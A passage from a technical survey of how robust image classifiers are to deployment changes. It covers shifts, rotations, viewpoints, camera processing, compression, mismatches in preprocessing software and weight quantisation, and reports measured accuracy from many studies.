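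*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes another approach, adaptive polyphase sampling, in which the network chooses which samples to keep by their content instead of their position. In the striped example, it could keep the 1s in both cases. This makes the network perfectly stable under cyclic shifts by whole pixels, but a turning camera does not produce cyclic shifts.

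### Realistic shifts and newer networks

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving a 224-pixel crop within a 256-pixel image. One column of pixels leaves the crop and a new one enters on the other side. For 1,000 ImageNet images, they measured how often the label stayed the same after a random one-pixel shift and after the most harmful one. They also checked whether the network's internal features still matched the same image among 1,300 from its class.

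| Network | Accuracy | Same label, random shift | Same label, worst shift | Same matching image, random shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 94.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 86.3% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.8% |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 74.9% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 98.2% |

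Two larger, newer networks, DINOv2 (a vision transformer) and ConvNeXt-L (a convolutional network), changed their labels less than half as often as ResNet-50, so the improvement does not depend on one design. Their features were much less stable than their labels, which matters for systems that use the features directly, such as image search.

Shifman and Weiss propose crop selection, which needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every possible crop of the image, and only the highest-scoring crop goes to the classifier. After a small shift, the same crop usually scores highest, so the classifier receives exactly the same pixels. With DINOv2, the method lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The crop does not have to be well centred on the object, as long as the formula picks it consistently.

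Vision transformers have their own difficulty with shifts. Their patches have fixed positions and are often 16 pixels wide, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. Most also add a code for each patch's position. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) removed the position codes from XCiT-Small, a transformer with some convolutional layers, added anti-aliasing throughout and used a form of attention compatible with shifts.

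| XCiT-Small | Original | Adaptive sampling | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without shift | 82.0% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Same label, whole-pixel shift | 91.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Same label, half-pixel shift | 89.8% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy under the worst whole-pixel shift, up to 6 pixels each way | 70.9% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Training time | 69 hours | 98 hours | 487 hours |

These shifts were cyclic, which favours both modified networks. But the alias-free version also did best in a test with moving crops, where an ordinary vision transformer lost the most accuracy. Its main drawback is that it takes seven times as long to train, which is hard to justify if a large pretrained model with crop selection is stable enough.

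### Rotations: random and worst cases

Engstrom and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 24 pixels in each direction, filling the gaps with black. To measure worst-case accuracy, they tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each image and counted the image as correct only if the network labelled every version correctly.

| Change | Random choice | Worst case for each image |
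|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Shift only | 73.2% | 60.4% |
| Rotation only | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| Both | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Lost content at the edges does not explain the drop. Engstrom and colleagues surrounded the images with enough black that nothing left the frame, and trained a network on such images. Its accuracy was 73.6% without changes, 46.6% with random changes and 15.4% in the worst case.

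A camera knocked 10 degrees out of line rotates every image by the same amount. Neither column measures accuracy in this case, because the random figure averages over many angles and the worst-case figure uses a different angle for each image, as an opponent might. A team should therefore plot accuracy against angle and read off the value at the largest mounting error it expects. A grid of test angles also skips the angles between its steps, but mathematical proofs can cover a whole range of rotations.

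Training with random rotations and shifts raised accuracy on randomly rotated and shifted images from 63.4% to 68.6% but lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 76.0% to 66.0%. Generating ten random versions of each training image and training on the one with the highest error worked better. Accuracy was 76.1% on unchanged images, 73.2% under random changes and 52.8% in the worst case, but training took about six times as long.

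Rotation still affects large pretrained models. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares the features of original and rotated images for CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP (a successor to CLIP) and the vision part of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Similarity fell as the angle increased for all four, most steeply for DINOv2. However, less similar features do not always lead to a wrong label.

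*What DINO saw* (2026) measures task performance, but on segmentation (labelling each pixel) instead of classification. With a simple layer on top of DINOv2, the average overlap between predicted and true regions barely changed after a cyclic shift, from 0.762 to 0.760. It fell to 0.476 when the images were flipped upside down and to 0.456 after a quarter turn.

The question-answering models in *VLM-RobustBench* show a similar weakness. On the more visual of the benchmark's two question sets, scores fell by an average of 10.3 points when images were flipped upside down and 6.9 when they were flipped left to right. These drops somewhat overstate the weakness, because mirroring an image can change the right answer to a question about left and right, and it makes text hard to read. The strongest rotation, shear and perspective settings each caused a smaller average drop than the upside-down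 flip.

Measurements of ImageNet accuracy at moderate angles, such as 5 or 10 degrees, are hard to find for these newer models, so teams that mount cameras at uncertain angles will have to measure it themselves.

### Unusual viewpoints

Testers usually render three-dimensional models when they need to show the back or underside of an object, because rotating a photograph does not reveal those views. For *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 everyday objects without a background, upright and turned in various directions. People and AI models chose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would score 50%.

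Four of five image classifiers labelled all 51 upright objects correctly, and the fifth missed one. On turned objects, the best of the five, SWAG, scored 70.1%, while people with unlimited time scored 98.9%. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 97.7%, but the GPT-4 and Claude models tested at the time did clearly worse on turned objects than on upright ones.

The selection of pictures makes the classifiers look worse than they would on random poses. Ollikka and colleagues chose almost half of the turned pictures because another network, EfficientNet, had mislabelled them, and they offered its wrong answer as the alternative to the correct label. SWAG scored 82% on the turned pictures that EfficientNet had labelled correctly. People were still almost perfect on these, so selection explains only part of the gap between people and classifiers. In an earlier study, EfficientNet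 failed on 14.5% of random poses when it wasn't given two labels to choose from.

Other tests search for bad viewpoints. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) introduced ImageNet-V+, a larger successor to ImageNet-V with 100,000 images of 1,000 synthetic objects. A program chose the viewpoints to make classifiers fail, so scores on ImageNet-V+ are worst-case figures. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* that training on such viewpoints significantly improved several classifiers.

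Some viewpoints provide too little information for any classifier to identify the object. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), an analysis of nine foundation models, distinguishes uncommon views from accidental ones, such as a painting seen edge-on. More varied training images might help a classifier recognize a cushion from an uncommon view, but identifying an edge-on painting may require a second camera or a later frame.

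Recent models also differ in how well they handle new viewpoints. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tests how well models segment an object from new angles, given labelled reference views. Performance usually fell as the camera moved further from the reference views. DINOv3, DINOv2, the original DINO and CLIP were the most robust, while SigLIP2's performance fell much more at extreme angles. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, however, DINOv2 was the most sensitive of four models to rotation, and SigLIP was among the least sensitive. The tasks and model versions differ, but the contrast is a reason not to substitute rotation tests for photographs from new viewpoints.

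## Image processing, compression and preprocessing software

Software can change the images a classifier receives even when the classifier and the camera's position, lens and sensor stay the same. An update or a new supplier can alter the image signal processor (ISP), the compression program, or the software that decodes and resizes the images.

### Inside the image signal processor

Cameras differ in the order and details of their processing, but a typical ISP works through these steps:

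1. Demosaicing fills in the two colours that each pixel did not record. As *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) explains, different algorithms reconstruct edges, textures and colour details in different ways.
2. Denoising smooths out random errors. A strong setting also removes fine texture, such as fur.
3. White balance multiplies the red, green and blue values so that white objects look white. The camera first has to estimate the colour of the light, and it can get this wrong.
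4. The tone curve brightens dark areas. A simple curve raises each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 1/γ. With γ = 2.2, a pixel at 18% of full brightness gets the value 117 out of 255. With γ = 1.8, it gets 98. Many ISPs use a different curve for each region of the picture, according to *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017).
5. Sharpening exaggerates edges. A common formula is α × original + (1 − α) × blurred copy. If a pixel has the value 120 and its blurred copy 110, α = 2 raises it to 130 and α = 4 raises it to 150.

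ISP chips are mostly closed designs with a limited set of adjustable values, as *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) describes. Engineers traditionally tune these values by eye and with measures of image quality, so the results may not suit a classifier. High-end phones often run some steps in software, so an update could replace a whole step instead of retuning it. The differences between phone cameras are consistent enough that *Uni-ISP* (2024) proposes using them to identify which camera took a photograph.

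Some processing steps affect a classifier's accuracy much more than others. In *ISP4ML* (2019), networks trained on images with a tone curve applied were 5.8% more accurate than networks trained on raw sensor data. White balance added a little more accuracy, and traditional denoising made almost no difference. Each network was trained on images with its own kind of processing, so the experiment shows which steps help a classifier learn, but not how changing a step after training affects it.

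A tester can simulate such a change by running raw files through a software ISP and replacing one step at a time. But most labelled datasets contain only processed images, so testers often have to imitate the effect on those.

### Wrong white balance

White balance errors are hard to imitate on a finished photograph because the camera applies the tone curve and other non-linear steps after white balance. Scaling the photograph's colour channels therefore doesn't reproduce the errors accurately, so Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, copied them from real examples.

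One method of simulating white balance errors was built from 1,797 correctly balanced photographs and ten altered versions of each, made with five white balance settings and two colour styles. For each version, a program calculated a formula that turns the correct colours into the altered ones, using the red, green and blue values, their squares and their products. To alter a new photograph, the program finds the 25 correctly balanced photographs with the most similar colours and applies a weighted average of their formulas.

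Afifi and Brown made ten versions of nearly every ImageNet validation image, 491,010 in total, and tested six networks of the time. Accuracy fell by 10.2 to 11.2 percentage points across the networks (11.1 for ResNet-50). One of the five settings usually looks close to correct, so the drop for a strong colour cast is probably larger than these averages.

Another, more realistic test uses 15,098 pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, produced from 518 raw files with Adobe's raw converter. The table shows AlexNet's accuracy after four kinds of training.

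| Training images | Automatic white balance | Varied white balance |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| With random changes of hue, saturation and brightness | 79.0% | 77.1% |
| With random shifts of red, green and blue | 79.1% | 77.9% |
| With imitated white balance errors | 79.9% | 78.8% |

Without special training, AlexNet lost 5.8 points here, compared with 13.6 points on CIFAR-10 images with imitated errors. The two tests used different pictures, so the larger loss does not necessarily mean that the imitated errors are too harsh. In the table, training with simple colour shifts gained 4.5 points, compared with 5.4 for training with imitated errors, so a team without raw files can get much of the protection from ordinary colour augmentation.

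### Five phones photographing the same pictures

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues compared whole phones. They mounted five phone models in front of a computer screen in a dark room and used each to photograph the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks. MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network designed for phones, then labelled the photographs.

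Accuracy was similar for all five phones, at 59% to 64%. But for 14–17% of the pictures, the network was right with at least one phone and wrong with at least one other. The study calls this percentage "instability". It can be high even when accuracy is similar, because the network can make about the same number of errors with each phone but on different pictures.

To find the causes, Cidon and colleagues varied one part of the process at a time:

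| What varied | Versions | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole phone | 5 | 59–64% | 14–17% |
| Program that converts raw files (ImageMagick or Photoshop) | 2 | 54.8% and 50.0% | 14.1% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 4 | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 3 | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| Phone running the network on identical files | 5 | Not given | 0.6% |

The image signal processor (ISP) appears to be the largest cause, since two desktop converters alone produced 14.1% instability. However, these percentages do not add up to a total, and comparing more versions can only raise the instability. The converters also stand in for real phone ISPs, which the researchers could not access directly. Some instability does not come from software. The same untouched phone took two photographs about a second apart, and the classifier labelled one "bubble" and the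 other "water bottle".

Saving raw files on two of the phones and converting them the same way reduced instability by only 11.5% on average. Training the network with a penalty for giving different outputs for a photograph and an altered copy of it worked better. Instability between an iPhone and a Samsung phone was about 7% after ordinary retraining. With the penalty, it fell to 3.9% when the altered copies were matching photographs from the other phone, and to 4.2% with only ten iPhone photographs per class. Making the copies by randomly changing colour, contrast and JPEG quality reduced it to 4.5% without any photographs from the second phone.

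### JPEG compression

JPEG compression separates brightness from colour and often stores colour at a lower resolution. It then divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 values and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from an even tone to a fine checkerboard. A number called a coefficient records how much of each pattern the block contains.

Most of the loss comes from rounding these coefficients. The encoder divides each one by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, and the decoder multiplies it by the step size again:

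- With a step of 10, a coefficient of 15 becomes 1.5, which rounds to 2. The decoder restores it as 20.
- With a step of 40, it becomes 0.375, which rounds to 0, so the pattern vanishes from the block.

The rounding error can be up to half the step size. Encoders generally use larger steps for fine patterns, so fine detail disappears first. Because each block is rounded separately, neighbouring blocks may no longer match, and their borders become visible.

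The quality setting controls the step sizes. In the widely used libjpeg software, the steps at quality 25 are twice as large as at quality 50, and those at quality 7, the strongest level in ImageNet-C, are about seven times as large as at quality 50. The scale varies between programs, so a tester should use the deployed system's encoder if possible.

Mild compression usually has little effect on average accuracy. In *A Perspective on Deep Vision Performance with Standard Image and Video Codecs* (2024), networks that label every pixel kept most of their accuracy at quality settings above 90, but one failed completely at quality 3. CLIP's classification accuracy also fell only slightly in Liu and colleagues' tests. According to the phone study, individual labels can change even when average accuracy does not.

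Most test photographs are already JPEG files, so tests that simulate compression usually compress them a second time, whereas a camera compresses fresh sensor data only once. The accuracy drop therefore measures the effect of further compression, and the "clean" score already includes some loss from the first.

### Reduced colour depth

Colour depth is the number of bits that store each colour value. With n bits there are 2ⁿ possible levels. To simulate a lower depth, a program rounds each value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest level:

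rounded x = round(x × (2ⁿ − 1)) ÷ (2ⁿ − 1)

Storing each pixel value in 4 bits allows 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 100 becomes 102. With 2 bits, only 0, 85, 170 and 255 remain, and 100 becomes 85. Smooth areas such as the sky then break up into visible bands.

*RawVLA* (2026), a study of cameras on robot arms, tests rounding both before the ISP, with 2 to 6 bits, and after it, with 2 to 7 bits. Rounding the raw data does much more damage to dark areas. In 4-bit raw data, the lowest level above black is one fifteenth of full brightness, which a tone curve with γ = 2.2 turns into a pixel value of 74. Every darker tone becomes either black or 74, while a finished image rounded to 4 bits still has levels at 17, 34, 51 and 68.

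### Transfer errors

In an uncompressed image, one wrong bit changes one colour value of one pixel, for example from 100 to 228. The same error can ruin much of a JPEG image. JPEG uses short codes for common values and long codes for rare ones, so a wrong bit can make the decoder misread where the next code begins. The damage may then continue to the next restart marker or, if there is none, to the end of the image.

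To simulate transfer errors, a tester flips bits or removes data in the compressed file and then decodes it. Flipping bits in the decoded pixels would not reproduce how errors spread during decoding. This spread may be why bit errors reduced accuracy so much in ImageNet-3DCC.

Many systems attach a checksum to each piece of data and discard pieces that arrive damaged. The classifier would then encounter a missing or repeated frame instead of a corrupted one, so a realistic test should also discard damaged pieces.

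### *SysNoise*: when deployment software differs from training software

Engineers may change the software that loads images to make loading faster. In *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (2026), the fastest decoders loaded a mixed set of JPEG files about 1.4 times as fast as Pillow, a common Python image library. Engineers may also need to change the software for small devices, which can't always run the original.

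*SysNoise* is the main experiment on the resulting mismatches. The researchers trained networks with DALI, NVIDIA's image-loading library, then changed parts of the software for the test. The table shows the accuracy drop in percentage points for ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base and MCUNet, a network for microcontrollers and the smallest model in the study.

| Mismatch | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | MCUNet |
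|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76.39% | 84.63% | 63.40% |
| Decoder, average | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Resizing method, average | 0.75 | 0.43 | 4.02 |
| Resizing method, worst | 1.69 | 0.74 | 9.31 |
| Colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Pooling mode | 1.24 | – | – |
| 16-bit precision | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8-bit precision | 0.06 | 1.12 | 0.04 |
| Combined | 3.95 | 2.89 | 9.97 |

Resizing accounted for most of MCUNet's loss. Within a family of networks, larger versions usually lost less. The combined drop was 4.39 points for EfficientNet-B0 and 2.32 for the larger EfficientNet-B4. This is a problem because the smallest networks run on the devices most likely to need different software.

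*RobustMQ* (2023), a benchmark of networks with low-precision weights, divides the drop in accuracy by the clean accuracy to make networks easier to compare. The combined mismatches reduce ResNet-50's accuracy by 5.2% of its clean value and MCUNet's by 15.7%.

**Resizing.** Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the closest pixel, bilinear resizing combines four pixels and bicubic resizing sixteen. Methods with the same name can also differ. When a program shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height, each new pixel replaces a block of 16. Plain bilinear resizing averages only the four pixels in the middle of the block, which causes aliasing. With anti-aliasing, it averages over the whole block. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), a speed comparison of image-loading software, explicitly disables anti-aliasing in two libraries so that the methods match.

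In an extreme example from *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) shrank an artificial black-and-white pattern from 6 × 6 to 3 × 3 pixels with nearest-neighbour resizing. Pillow produced a completely black image, and OpenCV, another common library, produced a completely white one.

Some of the accuracy drop that *SysNoise* attributes to decoders may come from resizing. An earlier test by Wang and colleagues, ImageNet-S, included three decoders and six resizing methods. Their ResNet-50 scored 78.1% when DALI loaded the images, and 77.4% with the Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg decoders, each followed by Pillow's bilinear resizing. Switching to OpenCV's bilinear resizing raised accuracy to 78.0%, which recovered most of the loss without DALI's decoder.

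Changing only the decoder can still lower accuracy. In another *SysNoise* experiment, a ResNet-50 trained with Pillow lost 1.1 points when FFmpeg decoded the test images, but nothing when OpenCV did. The size of the effect therefore depends on the pair of programs and perhaps on their versions.

**Colour conversion.** Many hardware decoders produce images in YUV format, which stores one value for brightness and two for colour. Converting to YUV and back rounds the values, so with the standard formulas, pure red changes from (255, 0, 0) to (254, 0, 0). Many YUV formats also store colour at a lower resolution, which blurs coloured edges. These changes hardly affected convolutional networks but had a larger effect on the transformers. Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, lost 1.21 points of accuracy.

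**Pooling mode.** A pooling layer shrinks a network's internal features, and software packages differ in how they round the output size when it isn't a whole number. For ResNet-50, the output size formula gives 56.5 rows and columns, which some software rounds down to 56 and other software rounds up to 57. Even with identical stored weights, the extra row and column alter the features at the right and bottom edges.

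**Precision.** Storing numbers in 16 bits made practically no difference to accuracy, but storing them in 8 bits lowered ViT-Base's accuracy by more than a point. The section on quantised weights explains how the numbers are rounded.

### Remedies for software mismatches

In *SysNoise*, data augmentation methods such as AugMix and DeepAugment made ResNet-50 less sensitive to changes in decoder and pooling mode but more sensitive to changes in resizing and to low precision. None helped with all five types of mismatch. These methods train a network to tolerate large, visible changes, while a software mismatch makes tiny changes, mostly along edges, in a pattern that differs for each program.

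Adversarial training can make a network more stable, but often at the cost of accuracy. The results of Wang and colleagues for ResNet-50 show the trade-off:

| Adversarial training | Pillow bilinear resizing | Pillow nearest-neighbour resizing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 70.6% | 5.0 points |
| Mild | 75.2% | 71.7% | 3.5 points |
| Strongest | 54.3% | 53.9% | 0.4 points |

Mild training gave a small but real benefit. The strongest training nearly closed the gap, but only because it made the network perform much worse with both methods.

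The effect of adversarial training also depends on the network's design. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), which compared 49 designs, found that adversarial training made vision transformers more robust to software mismatches. *SysNoise* found that adversarial training mostly did harm, but tested it only on convolutional networks. The rankings in *Robust ART* also show that ImageNet-C is a poor substitute for a software test. EfficientNet-B4 came first on ImageNet-S but was not among the top five on ImageNet-C.

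Test-time adaptation did the most harm. *SysNoise* tested TENT, which keeps adjusting a network during use to make its predictions more confident. TENT increased ResNet-50's average drop from 0.98 to 4.81 points for decoders and from 0.75 to 4.67 for resizing. The paper suggests that the mismatches are so small that TENT's adjustments do more damage than the mismatches themselves.

Mixed training, the simplest remedy, was also the most successful. The program picks a decoder or resizing method at random while loading the training images. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy across six resizing methods.

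| Resizing method in training | Best test method | Worst test method | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| Pillow nearest-neighbour | 76.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% |
| OpenCV bilinear | 76.7% | 75.2% | 76.0% |
| Mixed | 76.4% | 75.8% | 76.2% |

Mixed training works because it exposes the network to the differences it will encounter later. All six test methods were part of the training mix, so this experiment does not show how well the network handles an unfamiliar program. A developer who controls the device can avoid these differences by using the same decoder and resizing method in training and deployment.

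### Mistakes that cause no error message

Some preprocessing faults are plain programming mistakes, and they can cost far more accuracy than a change of decoder. The program keeps running and returns labels, so nobody may notice. Li, Dakkak and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking*, and Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021), in *ML-EXray*, describe several:

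- OpenCV stores colours in the order blue, green, red, while many networks expect red first. A red stop sign then looks blue to the network.
- A network may expect values from −1 to 1 but receive values from 0 to 1. Black then arrives as mid-grey, and the whole picture looks washed out.
- A phone may deliver a picture turned by 90 degrees.
- A developer may leave out a crop that the original test used. For the network Inception-v3, the standard procedure keeps the central 87.5% of the picture before resizing it.

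Qiu and colleagues built a tool that finds preprocessing faults. It records the data after each step on the device, runs the same images through a correct reference program and reports the first step where the results differ. For example, if swapping the red and blue channels makes the data match, the fault is the colour order. Fixing the faults improved accuracy by up to 30%.

### Later tests of preprocessing

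Some later studies of preprocessing in other tasks found much larger effects than *SysNoise* did. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) compares two ways of fitting ultrasound images into a network's fixed input size. Stretching the images gave an average error of 49.5 mm, while letterboxing, which keeps the proportions and fills the gaps with a border, gave 16.6 mm. Stretching made every head seem too small. A classifier may tolerate distorted proportions better than a network that measures lengths, but the comparison is easy to repeat for any classifier.

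Large models that answer questions about images are also sensitive to borders. In *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), adding a border on all sides lowered accuracy by at most 10%, while extending the image in only one direction lowered it by 5–18%. This is probably because long, narrow images are rare in training, so the models handle positions in them poorly.

Some of these models also process an image differently depending on its size, for example by cutting it into more tiles above a certain width, so a one-pixel difference in size can change the procedure. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) proposes testing this with pairs of images that differ in size by one pixel. In some pairs the two images fall on opposite sides of such a limit, and in others both fall on the same side. If answers change more often across the limit, the extra changes come from the switch in processing and not from the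 resizing itself.

### Traces of the camera in embeddings

Preprocessing can also influence a classifier without visibly damaging the picture. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined the embeddings of 47 networks in three groups: those trained on labelled ImageNet images, those trained on unlabelled images (such as DINOv2), and those trained on images with text (such as CLIP).

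In a first experiment, researchers processed ImageNet photographs in different ways and trained a simple classifier to recognise the processing from each image's embedding alone. The six JPEG settings combined a quality of 75, 85 or 95 with one of two ways of storing colour. Guessing would be right 17% of the time, but the classifier could exceed 80% accuracy with embeddings from CLIP-type models. It could also exceed 80% for sharpening and for the amount of resizing, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

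The embeddings also contain traces of the camera. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr and masked the central 95% of each to limit clues from its subject. The classifier predicted the camera's manufacturer correctly more than 20% of the time with every CLIP-type model, and more than 30% of the time with some. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be correct about 11% of the time.

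To test whether these traces affect recognition, the team used a classifier that assigns the most common label among the ten training images with the most similar embeddings. Accuracy usually fell only slightly when all the training images had been processed differently from the test image. It fell much more when only training images from the wrong classes shared the test image's processing, because this made their embeddings more similar to the test image's. JPEG settings had the strongest influence, and the resizing formula had almost none. CLIP-type models were the most sensitive, and networks trained without labels were the least.

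A second experiment used 730 pairs of photographs of the same scene, one taken with a modern smartphone and one with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, a model had to find its partner. Some models did this almost perfectly when all the other candidates came from the partner's type of camera. The success rate of one of these models fell below 85% when the other candidates came from the same type of camera as the given photograph.

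CLIP probably retains traces of image processing because its training uses little augmentation. When Ramos and colleagues added random colour changes, greyscale and blur to the training of a CLIP-type model, the traces became much weaker and affected recognition much less. But some SigLIP models contain weaker JPEG traces without such training, so augmentation cannot be the whole explanation.

A classifier can learn to recognize a class by traces of image processing when the processing correlates with the class, for example when most pictures of one disease come from one hospital's scanner. A standard robustness test would mostly miss this problem because it applies the same change to every class. A team can check for it by giving each class its own JPEG setting in the training images, then swapping the settings in the test images and measuring the drop in accuracy.

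## Quantised weights and activations

Training usually leaves a network's weights as 32-bit numbers. Quantising them to 8 bits cuts the memory they take up to a quarter, from about 102 MB to about 26 MB for ResNet-50, and often saves time, but it changes nearly every weight slightly. This change is deliberate and identical on every device that receives the file, unlike bit errors in a faulty memory chip.

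### Rounding to a grid

Uniform quantisation spaces the permitted values evenly across the range of the weights. With b bits:

step = largest absolute weight ÷ (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)
stored integer q = round(w ÷ step)
recovered weight w′ = step × q

With 4 bits, q runs from −7 to 7. In a layer whose largest weight is 0.7, the step is 0.7 ÷ 7 = 0.1, so a weight of 0.33 is stored as 3 and dequantised to 0.30. With 8 bits, the step is 0.7 ÷ 127, or about 0.0055, so the same weight is stored as 60 and dequantised to about 0.331.

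One unusually large weight makes the grid coarser for all the others. If the layer also contains a weight of 2.1, the 4-bit step triples to 0.3. A weight of 0.14, which rounded to 0.1 on the old grid, now rounds to 0, as does every other weight between −0.15 and 0.15. With 8 bits, the same outlier does little harm, and 0.14 rounds to 0.132.

Engineers can limit the damage by clipping the outlier to a smaller value, which causes a large error in one weight but reduces the rounding error in the rest. They can also give each filter its own quantisation step, so that an outlier affects only the filter it belongs to.

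### Weights and activations

Activations are the intermediate values that the layers compute from an image. Many are never negative, so a grid centred on zero would waste half its levels. *RobustMQ* gives a formula with an offset, called the zero-point:

q = round(a ÷ step) − zero-point
a′ = step × (q + zero-point)

If the activations run from 0 to 6, a 4-bit grid has a step of 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4. With a zero-point of 8, an activation of 1.1 rounds to 3 steps, is stored as 3 − 8 = −5, and is decoded as 1.2.

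The range of the weights is known before deployment, but the range of the activations depends on the image. Engineers therefore usually calibrate the network by running sample images through it and setting the steps from the results. Steps set from clean images may suit corrupted images badly. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) measured how far corruptions shift the stored integers of 6-bit vision transformers from their distribution on clean images. Its recalibration method reversed about half of the shift on average, ranging from 32% for elastic transform to 62% for contrast.

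Vision transformers are also hard to quantise because most use a function called GELU, which squeezes negative values into the range from −0.17 to 0 but leaves large positive values almost unchanged. *APHQ-ViT* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) found that GELU's outputs span a range of up to 40 in some layers. A 4-bit grid from −0.17 to 40 would have a step of about 2.7, so all the negative values and every positive value below about 1.3 would round to the same number.

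### After training or during training

Post-training quantisation rounds the weights and activations of a trained network. It needs at most a small set of calibration images, usually without labels. In training-time quantisation, the network continues to train with rounded weights and activations, so the weights can adapt to the rounding.

Quantising during training is usually more accurate at very low precision than quantising afterwards, but it takes far more computing time and data. Wu and colleagues compared the two using 3-bit weights and activations in the transformer DeiT-small, which had an accuracy of 79.9% before quantisation. Training-time quantisation reached 77.3% after about 170 hours on one graphics card, using 1.28 million images. Their own post-training method reached 68.8% in 62 minutes, using 1,024 images.

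Post-training quantisation can also fail badly on one network and work on another of the same design. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) compares a ResNet-18 that tolerates quantisation with one that does not. The fragile network also tended to do worse on many common corruptions. A corruption test might therefore give an early warning of quantisation failure, but a comparison of two networks is only weak evidence for this.

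### Simulated and real integer arithmetic

Many experiments only simulate quantisation. The program rounds each weight and activation to the grid but still multiplies them as floating-point numbers. Integer hardware multiplies the stored whole numbers, adds up the products and rescales the total at the end:

w × a ≈ weight step × activation step × q of the weight × (q of the activation + zero-point)

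For the weight of 0.33 and the activation of 1.1 above, this gives 0.1 × 0.4 × 3 × 3 = 0.36, compared with an exact product of 0.363. The simulation should give nearly the same result, but conversion software may merge layers, round totals differently or replace an operation that the chip lacks.

Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, tested networks before and after conversion to 8-bit files for small devices. On CIFAR-10, training-time quantisation had the highest average accuracy of all the compression methods before conversion. After conversion, ResNet-50 scored 62.9%, compared with 88% for the original network, and its mCE relative to the original was 201.7%, meaning it made about twice as many errors on corrupted images. Another 8-bit ResNet-50, which the team had also pruned and clustered, scored 92.7%,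 so the fault probably lay in that particular conversion and not in 8-bit arithmetic itself.

A model that stays accurate at 3 or 4 bits also won't necessarily run faster on a device. Precision below 8 bits usually needs special hardware, so Wu and colleagues measured speed at 8 bits. On an ordinary desktop processor, DeiT-small took 64 milliseconds per image, down from 100.

### *RobustMQ*: opposite results for attacks and corruptions

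*RobustMQ* tested four convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and RegNetX-600M), each quantised during training to 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits with three methods. DoReFa clips activations to a fixed range, PACT learns where to clip them, and LSQ learns the step size. Twelve of the 48 combinations failed to train properly, nine of them at 2 bits.

The table shows results for ResNet-50 quantised with LSQ. The attack could change each colour value by at most half a level on the 0–255 scale. The last column is the flip probability on ImageNet-P, averaged over the ten types of perturbation.

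| Bits | Clean accuracy | Average under 15 corruptions | Accuracy under attack | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 76.6% | 40.4% | 25.3% | 7.2% |
| 8 | 77.5% | 40.1% | 28.0% | 7.9% |
| 6 | 77.4% | 40.0% | 30.9% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 77.0% | 39.5% | 37.8% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 69.8% | 29.6% | 48.3% | 20.7% |

Fewer bits made the network more resistant to this attack but less accurate on corrupted images. A test on clean images would not have revealed the damage at 4 bits. The 4-bit network was slightly more accurate than the original on clean images, but it was 0.9 points less accurate on corrupted ones, and its labels flipped about one and a half times as often.

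Quantisation provides only limited resistance to attacks. Under medium and large attacks, accuracy fell to almost zero. With the smallest changes, the 2-bit network withstood all the attacks in the study on only 11.1% of images, compared with 3.0% for the original network. Rounding can also hide the gradients that an attacker uses to find harmful changes, so some of the gain may come from a less effective attack.

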